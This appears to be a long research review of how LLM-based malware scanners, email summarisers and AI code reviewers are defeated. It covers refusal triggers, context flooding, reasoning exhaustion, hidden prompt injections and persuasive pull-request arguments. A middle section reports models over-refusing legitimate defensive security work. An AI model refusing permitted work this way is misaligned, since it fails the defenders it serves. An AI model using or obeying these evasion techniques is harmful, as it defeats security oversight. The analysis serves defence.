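In the blocked cases, Cohen could see parts of the analysis as the models wrote it. They had begun to describe the suspicious code, and in some cases the planted text, before the guardrail replaced the answer with a refusal. The models had not mistaken the malware for harmless code. A more capable model might have written a better analysis, but the same guardrail would still have kept it from the operator.

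Testing a scanner in a chat window is a poor substitute for testing the actual pipeline. Gemini's chatbot handled the malware well, but its API blocked the same file, so an operator who tried the file only in the chatbot could have built a pipeline on the API without noticing the problem.

Cohen attributes the split to whether a guardrail ran before the analysis. That fits what he saw with Claude and Gemini but is less convincing for ChatGPT, which presumably has safety filters too. The products may all have filters but differ in what those filters block. Cohen could not check this because he observed the products from outside.

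Cohen's test shows that a refusal trigger from real malware could stop an analysis by a current product, which neither the Hades reports nor ESET's report had shown. However, the test covers one file on one date, and Cohen gives no trial counts, so a product might refuse on one run and complete the analysis on another. He also warns that the results will change as vendors adjust their guardrails. Because the test used general AI products rather than a marketplace's scanner, it does not show that any marketplace would have published the file.

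In Choi and colleagues' cover-story experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted the story best of the three models tested, but in JFrog's test Claude was the only product that never delivered an analysis. An operator who picked a scanner for its resistance to false explanations could therefore end up with the one that is easiest to stop from answering.

### Anthropic's reserved test string

Anthropic's string was meant to help developers test how their software handles refusals. When a guardrail stops Claude partway through an answer, an application may receive half a sentence and no explanation. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string let developers produce a refusal every time without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* publicly displayed the string.

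clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, compares it to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs detect on purpose so that users can check that they are working. The comparison suits the string's purpose but not its result. An antivirus program that finds the EICAR file reports a detection, which would normally block the file. The reserved string produced only a non-answer.

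The string soon appeared outside developers' tests. Someone put it on clawtom's discussion page on Wikipedia, and a scheduled automated session ended each time it fetched the page. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr reports that Claude ended conversations after reading files or web pages that contained the string, though not in every test. Frichette cites real malware that used the technique.

The string was more reliable than weapons text at causing refusals. Olejnik notes in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that the reserved string worked predictably, while ordinary safety keywords may or may not cause a refusal, depending on the provider's policy and the context. He describes an automated assessment in which a model reads a submitted document and then decides which checks to run. If the document contained the string, the run could end before any check started,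 and its record could look like a normal completion.

The string could also keep causing refusals long after a model first read it. Many applications resend the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so once the string was in the history, every later request failed until the application removed the string or cleared the history. If a scanner had checked a hundred files in one conversation and the tenth contained the string, it would have lost its verdicts on that file and the 90 after it. Starting a new conversation for each file would have limited the loss to one verdict.

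Frichette reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic has patched this behaviour and the string no longer causes a refusal. By 13 May the string had also disappeared from Anthropic's developer guide, then called *Streaming refusals*, and it is not in the later version, *Handle streaming refusals*. The removal alone would prove little, since other websites still print the string, so Frichette's report is the better evidence that it stopped working.

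Stored conversations remain a problem after the patch. Anthropic still tells developers in its guide to reset the conversation after any guardrail refusal, because continuing without a reset leads to more refusals. Weapons text that triggers a guardrail can therefore keep causing refusals, as the string did, although it is less reliable.

Frichette describes the string as a risk in how applications use Claude, not as a vulnerability in Claude. That is partly fair, because a well-written application would have recognised the refusal and not treated it as a pass. But Anthropic had also given strangers a reliable way to trigger refusals, and only Anthropic could remove it.

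### Ordinary refusals as cover

Models also refuse legitimate security work, so a scanner's refusal does not always indicate an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each exchange was one request and one answer. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all released in 2024.

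The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although every request came from a defender in an authorised competition. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack). They refused none of the requests for help reading system logs, which rarely involve the vocabulary of attacks.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict refusals. One that used a numerical representation of each request's meaning did well, but one that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of authorisation did little better than chance. This suggests the models were reacting to how closely a request resembled a harmful one, and not just to particular words.

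The models refused 21.8% of defenders' requests that included a claim of authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers rewrote the requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This could affect scanners, because an operator's prompt often tells the model that it is an authorised security analyst.

Campbell and colleagues report an even higher refusal rate, 50%, for requests that combined attack terms with a claim of authorisation. But judging from the other published rates, only about ten requests had both, so this figure is weak evidence.

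The task figures are probably too high as well. The researchers counted refusals with a program that searched for typical phrases, and they defined refusals to include vague answers that avoided useful detail. Three of them checked 200 responses by hand and, by majority vote, labelled only 35% as refusals, compared with the program's 50%.

The program and the people agreed on 80% of the 200. Together, these numbers imply that people confirmed 65 of the program's 100 refusals and found five it had missed among the other 100. If the same error rates held for every task, the true refusal rates would be about 26% for malware analysis and 31% for system hardening, which are still high for legitimate work.

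The study shows that refusals can be common in the kind of work a scanner does. Its refusal rates can't be applied to today's scanners, because the models are two years old and the students typed requests into a conversation instead of submitting files.

Even if a model rarely refuses harmless files, those refusals would make the ones caused by attacks hard to notice. Suppose a marketplace scans 10,000 harmless files in a week and its model refuses 1% of them. Attackers also upload five malicious files with refusal triggers, and all five work. The operator now has 105 refusals, and fewer than one in 20 came from an attack. After a few weeks in which nearly every refused file turns out to be harmless, the staff may stop looking closely, or someone may change the program to let refused files through.

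The harmless files among the 105 would also be hard to rule out quickly. If models refuse files because they resemble harmful requests, they are most likely to refuse genuine security tools, research code and collections of malware samples, which look suspicious for legitimate reasons.

More detailed refusal messages can help operators spot refusals caused by embedded text. In May 2026, Claude's API still returned guardrail refusals without any explanation. Anthropic's newer guide describes an added field that identifies the policy category behind the refusal, such as "cyber". An operator who records the category could notice that a package for reading spreadsheets had caused a refusal about weapons. When Claude writes the refusal itself, it arrives as ordinary text, which may not name a category.

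### Is strict refusal training to blame?

Cohen thinks a more cautious model can make an attacker's job easier, because caution gives the attacker a more dependable way to stop the scan. His test partly supports this, since the blocked models had already begun to describe the malware correctly. Campbell and colleagues add that this caution mainly hurts defenders. Attackers can choose models without such restrictions, while companies usually rely on models with safety training. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated agent may stop without finishing its task.

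However, a refusal lets malware through only if the pipeline accepts files the model refuses to scan, and an operator can change that without changing the model. Refusals also have benefits that neither Cohen nor Campbell and colleagues measured. A model that refuses requests for weapon designs may prevent serious harm, which might justify a few missed malware scans, especially if another check catches the malware.

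The result about authorisation is also less damning than it first appears, because attackers claim to have permission too, and a model can't verify the claim from the text of a request. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that such false claims are a common way to trick models, and suggest that training may have taught the models to distrust them. They propose that models take account of real authorisation, which an organisation can record and check. That would require proof from outside the conversation.

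Cohen attributes the blocked analyses to guardrails, and Anthropic's string worked because Anthropic had reserved it for testing, so much of the evidence isn't about training. A provider can adjust a guardrail for a particular service without retraining the model behind it. Anthropic already applies different restrictions to different models. In May 2026 its guide suggested that developers who got frequent refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 could try the smaller Haiku 4.5.

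The disagreement is largely about whether a safety system can distinguish a request for weapon designs from a file that contains one. If it can't, a provider has to choose between blocking dangerous requests and analysing malware that includes them. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen analysed JFrog's file despite the weapons text, so models can treat such text as evidence. But Cohen did not report whether the same products would refuse the request if a user made it directly. Until someone tests the same products both ways, these cases are stronger evidence against guardrails that don't account for why a model is reading a text than against strict refusal training.

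## Do the amount of text and the size of the file change the verdict?

File size seems to affect the verdict a great deal, and the amount of added text much less. When Cloudflare tested language models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts, the models caught nearly all of those under 500 KB but fewer than one in five of those over 3 MB. Adding comments that claimed the scripts were safe badly weakened one model and made several others more suspicious.

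### How a long file can hide a short passage

Every language model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can process at once. The operator's prompt, the suspect file and the model's answer must fit inside it. If a file is too long, the operator's software has to split it, summarise it or truncate it (cut part of it off). If the software keeps only the beginning of each file, an attacker can put harmless code first and malicious code after the cutoff, where the model won't process it.

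Suppose the script in the spreadsheet skill began with a complete copy of a real spreadsheet library, several megabytes long. The model might receive only the library and correctly report that it was harmless.

Dilution can happen even when the whole file fits in the model's context window. The model receives the malicious lines, but they are such a tiny part of the input that it may overlook them or give them too little weight. A window large enough to prevent truncation therefore doesn't necessarily prevent dilution.

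Neither trick has to look unusual. JavaScript developers routinely bundle libraries into the files they publish, so these files often contain just a few lines of custom code among megabytes of library code.

### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare's customers can run small programs, called Workers, on its servers. In March 2026, the company's threat researchers noticed a surge in Workers that operated VPNs and proxies. One contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI code reviewers, in several languages, which described the script as a legitimate private project that did routine work. The notices were a weak cover story because they didn't explain any of the script's suspicious behavior.

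Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes two tests of such notices. In the first, the researchers put them in a single block above code excerpts of about 2,000 tokens. Most of the cheaper models became more likely to call the code malicious. But a real scanner usually gets more than an excerpt, and some attackers scatter their comments through the file.

The second test used 100 whole Workers that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive through the blocking rules it uses in production. Fifty-two were phishing pages, 35 were proxies or tunnels, seven hosted files and six abused streaming services. The researchers inserted between one and 1,000 comments between random statements, in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian, and asked seven models whether each script was malicious or benign. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but it calls three "frontier" (flagship models)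 and four "non-frontier" (faster and cheaper ones).

The table shows the share of scripts that each model classified as malicious when the comments were in English. The last row is a simple average of the rows above it.

| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
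| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68% | 67% | 75% |

Only two models caught fewer scripts with 20 comments. Non-frontier 1 fell from 90% to 67%, and Non-frontier 3 lost five points. Four of the others improved, and one didn't change. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven caught more scripts than they had without any, and Non-frontier 2 improved the most, from 65% to 91%. Cloudflare's explanation is that so many repeated claims of safety are themselves a sign of fraud.

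The language of the comments also made some difference. At 1,000 comments, Non-frontier 3 caught 68% of the scripts with English comments and 82% of those with Russian ones. Frontier 1 caught 76% with English comments and 83% with any of the four foreign languages. Cloudflare's table hardly supports its claim that Frontier 2 was biased against Chinese and Arabic. Out of 100 scripts, Frontier 2 caught 69 with Chinese comments, 67 with Arabic and 68 with English.

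Like Choi and colleagues' experiment, the test included no harmless files, so a model that caught more scripts may just have become more likely to flag any file.

Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls across 23 variants of each script, but 100 scripts, 23 variants and seven models make only 16,100. The reported total would fit eight models exactly, so perhaps the researchers ran one model twice or left one out of the tables. This probably doesn't affect the main results, but nobody outside Cloudflare can check because Cloudflare didn't name the models.

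### Does a small share of comments fool the models?

Cloudflare considers the comments' share of the file more important than their number. When comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models caught 53.3% of scripts on average, compared with 67.3% of the unaltered scripts. The rate rose to 77.0% when comments made up 1 to 10% of the file, 97.9% at 25 to 50%, and 98.9% above 50%. Cloudflare gives no figure for 10 to 25%. It concludes that a few comments nudge a model towards a benign verdict without being treated as suspicious, and calls the range below 1% a "bypass zone".

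File size could explain most of this pattern more simply. Twenty comments might be several percent of a small script but far less than 1% of a 3 MB one. Large files therefore make up a larger share of the group below 1% than of the full set, and the models missed most large files even without added comments.

Cloudflare's figures by file size make it possible to test this, because they compare the same scripts with and without comments.

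| File size | Scripts | Caught with no added comments | Caught with 1 comment | Caught with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighted by the number of scripts in each row, these rates average 66.8% without comments, 65.1% with one comment and 66.9% with 20. The comments changed that average by less than two points, so they can't account for most of the 14-point drop in the "bypass zone".

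The mix of file sizes can change a group's detection rate even if comments have no effect. Without comments, the models caught about 96% of scripts under 500 KB and 32% of larger ones. At those rates, a group in which a third of the scripts were under 500 KB would have a detection rate of about 53%. In the full set, 54 of the 100 scripts were that small, but the share could quite plausibly fall to a third in a group that larger files are more likely to enter.

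The high rates at the other end have the same explanation. Comments can take up a quarter of a file only if the file is small or there are very many comments, so nearly all the scripts in those groups were probably small. The models already caught about 96% of small scripts that had no comments, so the comments can account for a rise of only two or three points.

In files over 3 MB, detection still fell from 17.6% without comments to 12.3% with 20 comments. Cloudflare doesn't report how much the models' answers vary from run to run, so the drop could be a real effect or ordinary variation. The models missed most of these files even when the attacker added no comments.

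The averages also hide opposite changes in different models. Non-frontier 1's drop from 90% to 67% can't come from the mix of file sizes, because both figures cover the same 100 scripts. The drop seems to have happened mostly among scripts of 500 KB or more. With 20 comments in the files, the models together caught at least 99% of the scripts under that size, so nearly all of Non-frontier 1's misses must have been larger scripts.

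That makes its original 90% surprising. To reach it, Non-frontier 1 must have called at least 36 of the 46 larger scripts malicious, while the average across all the models was about 15. Yet it had the smallest context window in the study, equivalent to about 376 KB of code, so it couldn't have processed any of those 46 scripts in full. It may have found real signs of abuse in the parts it received. Or it may have tended to call any incomplete or confusing file malicious, and the comments could then have made that verdict less likely. Testing it on large harmless scripts would show which explanation is right.

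Cloudflare's results are weak evidence about what a few well-written comments could do, even in a small file. Cloudflare inserted its comments with a script and acknowledges that they may have been less subtle than an attacker's. The comments were also general claims of safety, and in Choi and colleagues' experiment on Gemini, stories that explained a program's suspicious functions worked much better than a story that didn't.

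### Truncation or dilution?

Cloudflare blames both truncation and dilution for the low detection rate in large files. It says that models missed malicious code, such as code that sends stolen data through Telegram, when thousands of lines of library code surrounded it, even if it was inside the context window.

The published figures support truncation much better than dilution. The largest window in the study held about 2.8 MB of code, so no model could have read any of the 33 scripts over 3 MB in full. The researchers shortened 47 scripts to fit the models' limits, and 46 scripts were over 500 KB, so probably every script in the three lower rows of the table was too long for at least one model. Cloudflare doesn't say how often the part that a model received included the malicious code, so readers can't tell whether a model overlooked the code or never received it.

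File size itself may not have caused the misses. The researchers varied the number of comments but not the file sizes, so the large scripts were different programs from the small ones. More than a third of the scripts were proxies or tunnels. A model might classify a proxy as an ordinary program even if it breaks Cloudflare's rules, whereas a fake login page is plainly fraudulent. If most of the large scripts were proxies, some of the misses would come from different standards for what counts as malicious. Cloudflare doesn't break down file size by type of abuse.

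A better test would add increasing amounts of genuine library code to the small scripts that every model caught, then scan them again. To separate the two causes, the researchers could keep some padded files within the window and let others exceed it. They could also put the malicious code at the beginning, middle or end of different files.

Operators have good reason to worry even though the cause is unsettled. A scanner that labels more than four out of five large malicious files benign is failing, whether it overlooked the malicious code or never received it. Removing comments before the scan, as Cloudflare recommends, would remove the false claims but leave megabytes of library code in place.

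### Malformed answers

With the 1,000-comment variants, Frontier 1 and Frontier 3 also sometimes broke the required answer format, returning garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict. Cloudflare warns that an attacker could use these failures to stop a pipeline from blocking a file, even if the comments don't lead the model to judge the file safe.

Malformed answers may also have distorted the detection rates. Cloudflare left them out of its figures for comment share but doesn't say whether it did the same in its figures for each model. If it did, Frontier 1's rise from 67% to 76% might not be an improvement. Suppose the model caught the same 67 of 100 scripts as before but gave malformed answers on 12 that it had previously missed. Its detection rate would then be 67 out of 88, or 76%. Frontier 3's rise from 62% to 75% would require 17 such answers.

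Cloudflare recorded how often each model failed to give a usable verdict but didn't publish the numbers. These failure rates would matter as much to an operator as the detection rates. A fail-open pipeline publishes every file that gets a malformed answer, so leaving those answers out makes the scanner look safer than it is.

### Padding with one repeated phrase

An attacker without a large library to hide malicious code in can fill the file with text instead. ESET describes an npm package whose main JavaScript file repeats a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times and then runs a malicious script. ESET thinks the attacker hoped to fill the model's context window before the model reached the script.

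That much repetition would take up between 0.5 and about 2.4 MB. The smallest window in Cloudflare's study couldn't hold that much, but the largest could, so the outcome would depend on the scanner's model and how its software shortens long files. Such padding is also much easier to detect than library code. Ordinary software can find thousands of identical phrases and remove them, or report the file as suspicious, before a model reads anything.

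Socket reported an npm package that combined context flooding with prompt injection, comments meant to trigger a model's safety measures, and disguised JavaScript. It may be the same package. Combining these methods makes sense if the attacker doesn't know which scanner will read the file, because a model with a context window large enough for the padding might still obey an embedded instruction or refuse to analyze the file. Neither company names a scanner that the padding defeated.

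ESET also warns that a scanner may read only part of a file for reasons other than length. An unusual structure might cause the extraction software to miss some of the content, and a custom file type might be unreadable without the attacker's own tools. A larger context window wouldn't help in either case, because the missing code never reaches the model.

### Running out of time or money

A scanner that receives the whole file can still run out of time or tokens before it gives a verdict. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and operators pay for the tokens this uses, so they often limit the length of a reply or the time a scan may take. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the pipeline gets no verdict.

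*OverThink* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) showed how third-party text can prolong this reasoning. The attacker places a decoy problem in content that the model will read, and the model uses tokens on it as well as on the user's question. The attack is meant to leave the answer to the user's question intact, which makes it hard to notice. A scanner attacked this way could still return the correct verdict, but later and at a higher cost. It would fail to answer only if the extra reasoning pushed the model past a limit.

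In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), the most effective attack inputs produced about 19,000 reasoning tokens on average across ten models. The same models used 1,222 on simple factual questions, 4,276 on a set of short puzzles, and 12,338 on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a model could answer the ordinary questions but would typically run out of tokens before answering an attack input.

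A malware author may not get the same effect. The *ReasoningBomb* figures come from prompts that the attacker wrote in full, whereas a scanner's prompt tells the model to look for malicious code. The model might skip a puzzle in a comment. Analysing a large program can take a lot of reasoning even without an attack, so an operator who sets the limit too low will also get no answer on harmless files.

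Some related attacks need more than control of a file. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters its best inputs and keeps the variants that cause the longest reasoning. The attack needs feedback on many attempts, though not access to the model's internals. On a marketplace, each attempt could mean another upload, and the attacker might see only the verdict, not how many tokens the model used.

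*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that keeps a model reasoning until it reaches its maximum length, so it never gives a final answer. The attacker must build a backdoor, a hidden weakness, into the model before someone deploys it. An operator who downloads a model from an untrustworthy source might have reason to worry, but someone who only uploads a package couldn't carry out the attack.

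An attacker can also pretend that resources have run out. According to Mascellino, the North Korea-linked Mac backdoor contained 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, memory and disk errors, and repeated failures. SentinelLabs thinks they were meant to make an AI agent abandon or refuse the analysis. Raising the agent's limits would not have helped, because it would already have had all the time and memory it needed.

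Kumar and colleagues mention a later attack that tries to exhaust an agent's budget for tool calls. This could matter for a scanner like ClawHub's judge, which can inspect a skill's files itself. ESET adds that an attacker could steer an agent towards actions that need human approval and exploit the delay while the request awaits review.

When all scans share one budget, files that are expensive to scan can prevent other files from being scanned. If a marketplace can afford 7,000 ordinary scans a day and an attacker uploads packages that each cost seven times as much to scan, the money will run out after 1,000 of them. Every package that arrives later that day will go unscanned, including those from other uploaders. A fail-closed marketplace would stop publishing until the next day, and a fail-open one would publish the unscanned packages.

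## Do the same attacks work on email, code review, advertising and graded work?

Some of the same attacks work outside malware scanning. Researchers have made Google's Gemini add a false security warning to an email summary and made AI code reviewers approve code with known vulnerabilities. Scammers have hidden instructions in an advertising page, and academics have hidden them in manuscripts, but public reports do not show that these instructions changed a real decision.

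### Email summaries

An email can contain text that its reader never sees. Most emails use HTML, the language of web pages, which lets the sender choose the colour and size of every word. The sender can hide words by making them white on a white background or by setting their font size to zero. An AI summariser that receives the HTML still receives the hidden words.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack on Gemini in Google Workspace that a researcher reported to 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of AI vulnerabilities. A hidden instruction in an email told Gemini to end its summary with a warning that the reader's password had been compromised and a phone number to call. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added the warning. The email needed no attachment, so neither the user nor a spam filter would necessarily find it suspicious (TechRepublic,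 *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries*).

The reader made the harmful decision because Gemini's summary seemed to include a warning from Google. Gemini did not have to judge whether the email was safe. Opening the original email would help only a little, because the reader would find no warning there but might assume that Google had added it to the summary after noticing a problem with the account.

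Figueroa's example starts with a click, which may not always be necessary. According to TechSpot's *Google Gemini vulnerable to a stupidly easy prompt injection attack in Gmail*, Gmail's mobile app had begun producing summaries automatically.

Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that Google had seen no evidence of active attacks using this method and planned to add more defences to Gemini later in 2025. Figueroa notes that Google had already published mitigations for similar attacks from 2024, yet this one still worked in July 2025. Figueroa's report gives no success rate. It is good evidence that the attack was possible, but that was more than a year ago, so it doesn't show whether Gemini's current summaries are vulnerable.

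### Phishing emails with text for AI tools

Some security teams use language models to triage suspicious emails. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (August 2025) described a phishing campaign whose emails contained hidden text intended for these tools. The visible message imitated a Gmail notice and urged the recipient to act before a password expired.

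The hidden text was in the email's plain-text section, according to the blog promptbait (2025). Many emails carry the same message twice, once in HTML and once as plain text for programs that can't display HTML. Most recipients see only the HTML version, so the sender can put different text in the plain-text version. A triage tool that reads both will receive text that those recipients never see.

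The text seems to have been an attempt to waste the model's effort, much like the decoy problems in the previous section. In promptbait's interpretation, the sender wanted the AI to reason at length instead of labelling the email as phishing. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* lists delays and missed detections as possible results, and Cyber Security News writes only that a model "might be distracted". These sources describe an attempt without confirming that it bypassed a scanner. The campaign shows that at least one phisher expected AI tools to read the email.

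### Fixed comments against code reviewers

Software projects review proposed changes before adding them to their code. A contributor submits a pull request, which contains the changed code, a title and a description of the change's purpose. Many projects now have a language model review pull requests, and some may let it approve them. An attacker can submit a small change that removes a security check and exploit the gap later, so the pull request doesn't have to contain malware.

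The contributor writes the description and the code comments, so both can contain a cover story. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested a simple version of this. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and gave the same code to eight models with and without misleading comments. The comments claimed, for example, that a security team had approved the code or that another system checked the input.

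The table shows how many vulnerabilities each model detected. The last two columns give the number of programs whose result changed after Thornton added the comments.

| Model | Detected without comments | Detected with misleading comments | Newly missed | Newly detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
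| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the changes in detection rate is statistically significant. Thornton also tried more elaborate comments, such as invented review records with named reviewers, and they did no better. That part of the test covered only 30 programs, which were easier than the rest.

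The null result is more certain for some models than for others. Claude's result changed on one program out of 100, so a large effect is very unlikely. Llama's changed on 23, enough that the test could have missed a real drop of about ten points. Thornton ran each combination once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is surprising because the same model usually accepted the cover story in Choi and colleagues' malware experiment. The most likely reason is that this time it had all of the code, so it could check the comments. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, whereas in the malware experiment the model didn't have all of the code. The two experiments also used different tasks and stories, so this explanation is a guess.

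Comments that have no effect on average can still help an attacker. Llama caught 12 vulnerabilities without the comments but missed them when the comments were added. An attacker who could test several versions in advance would submit one that worked.

### Arguments refined against the reviewer

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) wrote pull requests that reintroduced 33 vulnerabilities developers had already fixed in 20 real software projects. They sent 17 to Claude Code and 16 to CodeRabbit, a specialised review service. They used private copies of the projects and gave Claude Code each project's own review instructions.

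When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. The researchers then ran 264 tests with different combinations of fixed phrases that appealed to authority, declared the code correct or misdescribed its purpose. Only one rejected pull request gained an approval, and the reviewer rejected it again in all five repeat runs. In some cases, the claims made the reviewer suspicious.

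Next, the researchers had a language model write a separate argument for each change. If the reviewer objected, the model revised the argument to answer the objection, up to ten times. The reviewer approved 15 of the 33 pull requests on the first try and 32 by the end, at an average cost of under $2 per attempt. In one case, the description contained a false mathematical proof that removing an authorisation check was harmless, and the reviewer rated the change's security ten out of ten.

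Four of those 32 had also passed with the plain description, so persuasion can account for the other 28. The researchers confirmed this by removing the descriptions, commit messages and comments, after which the reviewers rejected all 28. When the researchers resubmitted the successful versions, Claude Code approved them in 76% of runs and CodeRabbit in 66%.

The attack failed against CodeRabbit in one case, where the change reintroduced a function call that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged the call every time, regardless of the claims in the description.

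Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) got similar results with comments alone. Their paper, *ALIBI*, shares its name with the malware study by Choi and colleagues. They tested four vulnerability detectors on 125 cases in which a program could crash by using a missing memory address. Their attacking model read the detector's reasoning, wrote a false safety claim to counter it, and revised the claim if it failed. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases on every detector. Claims that steered the detector's reasoning or cited invented results from other security tools worked best.

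Those detectors ran on fairly weak models. Two used specialised models with about four and seven billion parameters, and the others used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The attacker could also try up to 60 comments per case and needed only one to work. If a detector missed a flaw 5% of the time by chance, 60 independent tries would include at least one miss about 95% of the time. A high success rate over many attempts therefore has to be compared with the rate for the same number of attempts without persuasion. Alexopoulos and colleagues did this for their own attack and found that resubmitting the plain version succeeded far less often than refining the argument.

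Thornton's null result is compatible with the success of these attacks. Stock claims mostly failed in both Thornton's test and the 264 tests with fixed phrases. The successful arguments addressed the specific code and the reviewer's objections to it, just as Choi and colleagues' best story explained each suspicious function. Many open-source projects publish the configuration of their AI reviewer, so an attacker can often prepare such an argument in private and show the project's real reviewer only the finished version.

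A scanner can have a high detection rate because it flags almost every file. In a separate test, Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 files that developers had fixed. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files, but also 96.8% of the fixed ones. Some alerts on fixed files identified other real bugs, but three-quarters of the alerts that the researchers checked by hand were false. Thornton didn't measure false alarms, though he counted a detection only if the answer contained a keyword for the right type of vulnerability.

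### Claims that a reviewer can't check

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of false description in *SEVRA-BENCH*. They reversed old security fixes and presented each change with 15 descriptions written by language models. Eight AI reviewers, each built on a different model, judged 1,062 of the resulting pull requests. The review prompt did not mention security.

Descriptions that referred to something outside the pull request were among the most effective. Some cited an earlier approval that had never happened, and others claimed the change was needed for compatibility with other software. With these two descriptions, the weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests. False claims that a reviewer could check against the code, such as a list of new tests that weren't there, worked less well.

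The description clearly changed some verdicts. GLM-5, one of the stronger models, was most vulnerable to the claim of earlier approval. Of the changes it approved under this claim, it rejected more than 80% when they came with other descriptions.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly resisted all 15 descriptions. In about a quarter of its reviews, Claude pointed out signs of deception, such as a fabricated justification. It had reacted to Choi and colleagues' cover story in much the same way.

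The weakest scores should be read with some caution because Melo and colleagues kept only pull requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had approved in a first round, then included both models among the eight they tested. Those two would have scored better on an unfiltered set.

### Repairing the code but leaving a way in

A contributor can also revise the code instead of the explanation submitted with it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, had an attacking model fix whatever the reviewer flagged while keeping the vulnerability exploitable in some other way. They used 159 known vulnerabilities and ran a working exploit against every approved version, so a version that fixed the vulnerability could not count as a successful attack.

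In one example, a package served files from a chosen folder, but a weak check let users reach neighbouring folders. The reviewer noticed this and asked for a stricter check. The attacker added it, and the reviewer tested it and approved the change. But the program still followed symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, so a link inside the folder could expose a file outside it.

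Over five rounds, this method succeeded 2.5 times as often as the best text-based attack on a reviewer that used Claude Sonnet 5, and 12.5 times as often on one that used GPT-5.5. Since no method can succeed more than 100% of the time, the best text-based attack fooled the Sonnet 5 reviewer in at most 40% of cases and the GPT-5.5 reviewer in at most 8%.

These limits are far below the 97% that Alexopoulos and colleagues reported, even though Gong and colleagues also tested that team's method. Newer models may be harder to persuade. The reviewers were also allowed to run the code, unlike Claude Code in the tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, and the attackers had five rounds instead of up to 11. Text still helped when attackers combined it with code changes. On Sonnet 5, adding edited descriptions and replies to code changes more than doubled the success rate.

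A filter that removes comments and descriptions would not stop an attack that works through the code itself. In the file-serving example, the reviewer reported a real problem and the attacker fixed it. The reviewer then wrongly treated that fix as evidence that the whole change was safe.

### Advertising pages

Advertising platforms may use AI to check whether an advertisement and the page behind it follow their rules. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page with text aimed at such a checker. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts at prompt injection, most of them hidden from visitors. The text combined an override instruction to approve the advertisement with a thin cover story that a compliance team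 had already validated it.

The 24 attempts delivered much the same message in different ways. Some were hidden by their size, colour or position. Others were encoded or written in several languages, and a script assembled some only after the page had loaded, when an early scan might already have finished. Repetition makes it more likely that at least one copy gets past a filter and reaches the model, but it also gives a defender more chances to notice something wrong. The attacker had labelled the methods in the page's code, perhaps while working through a list of known tricks.

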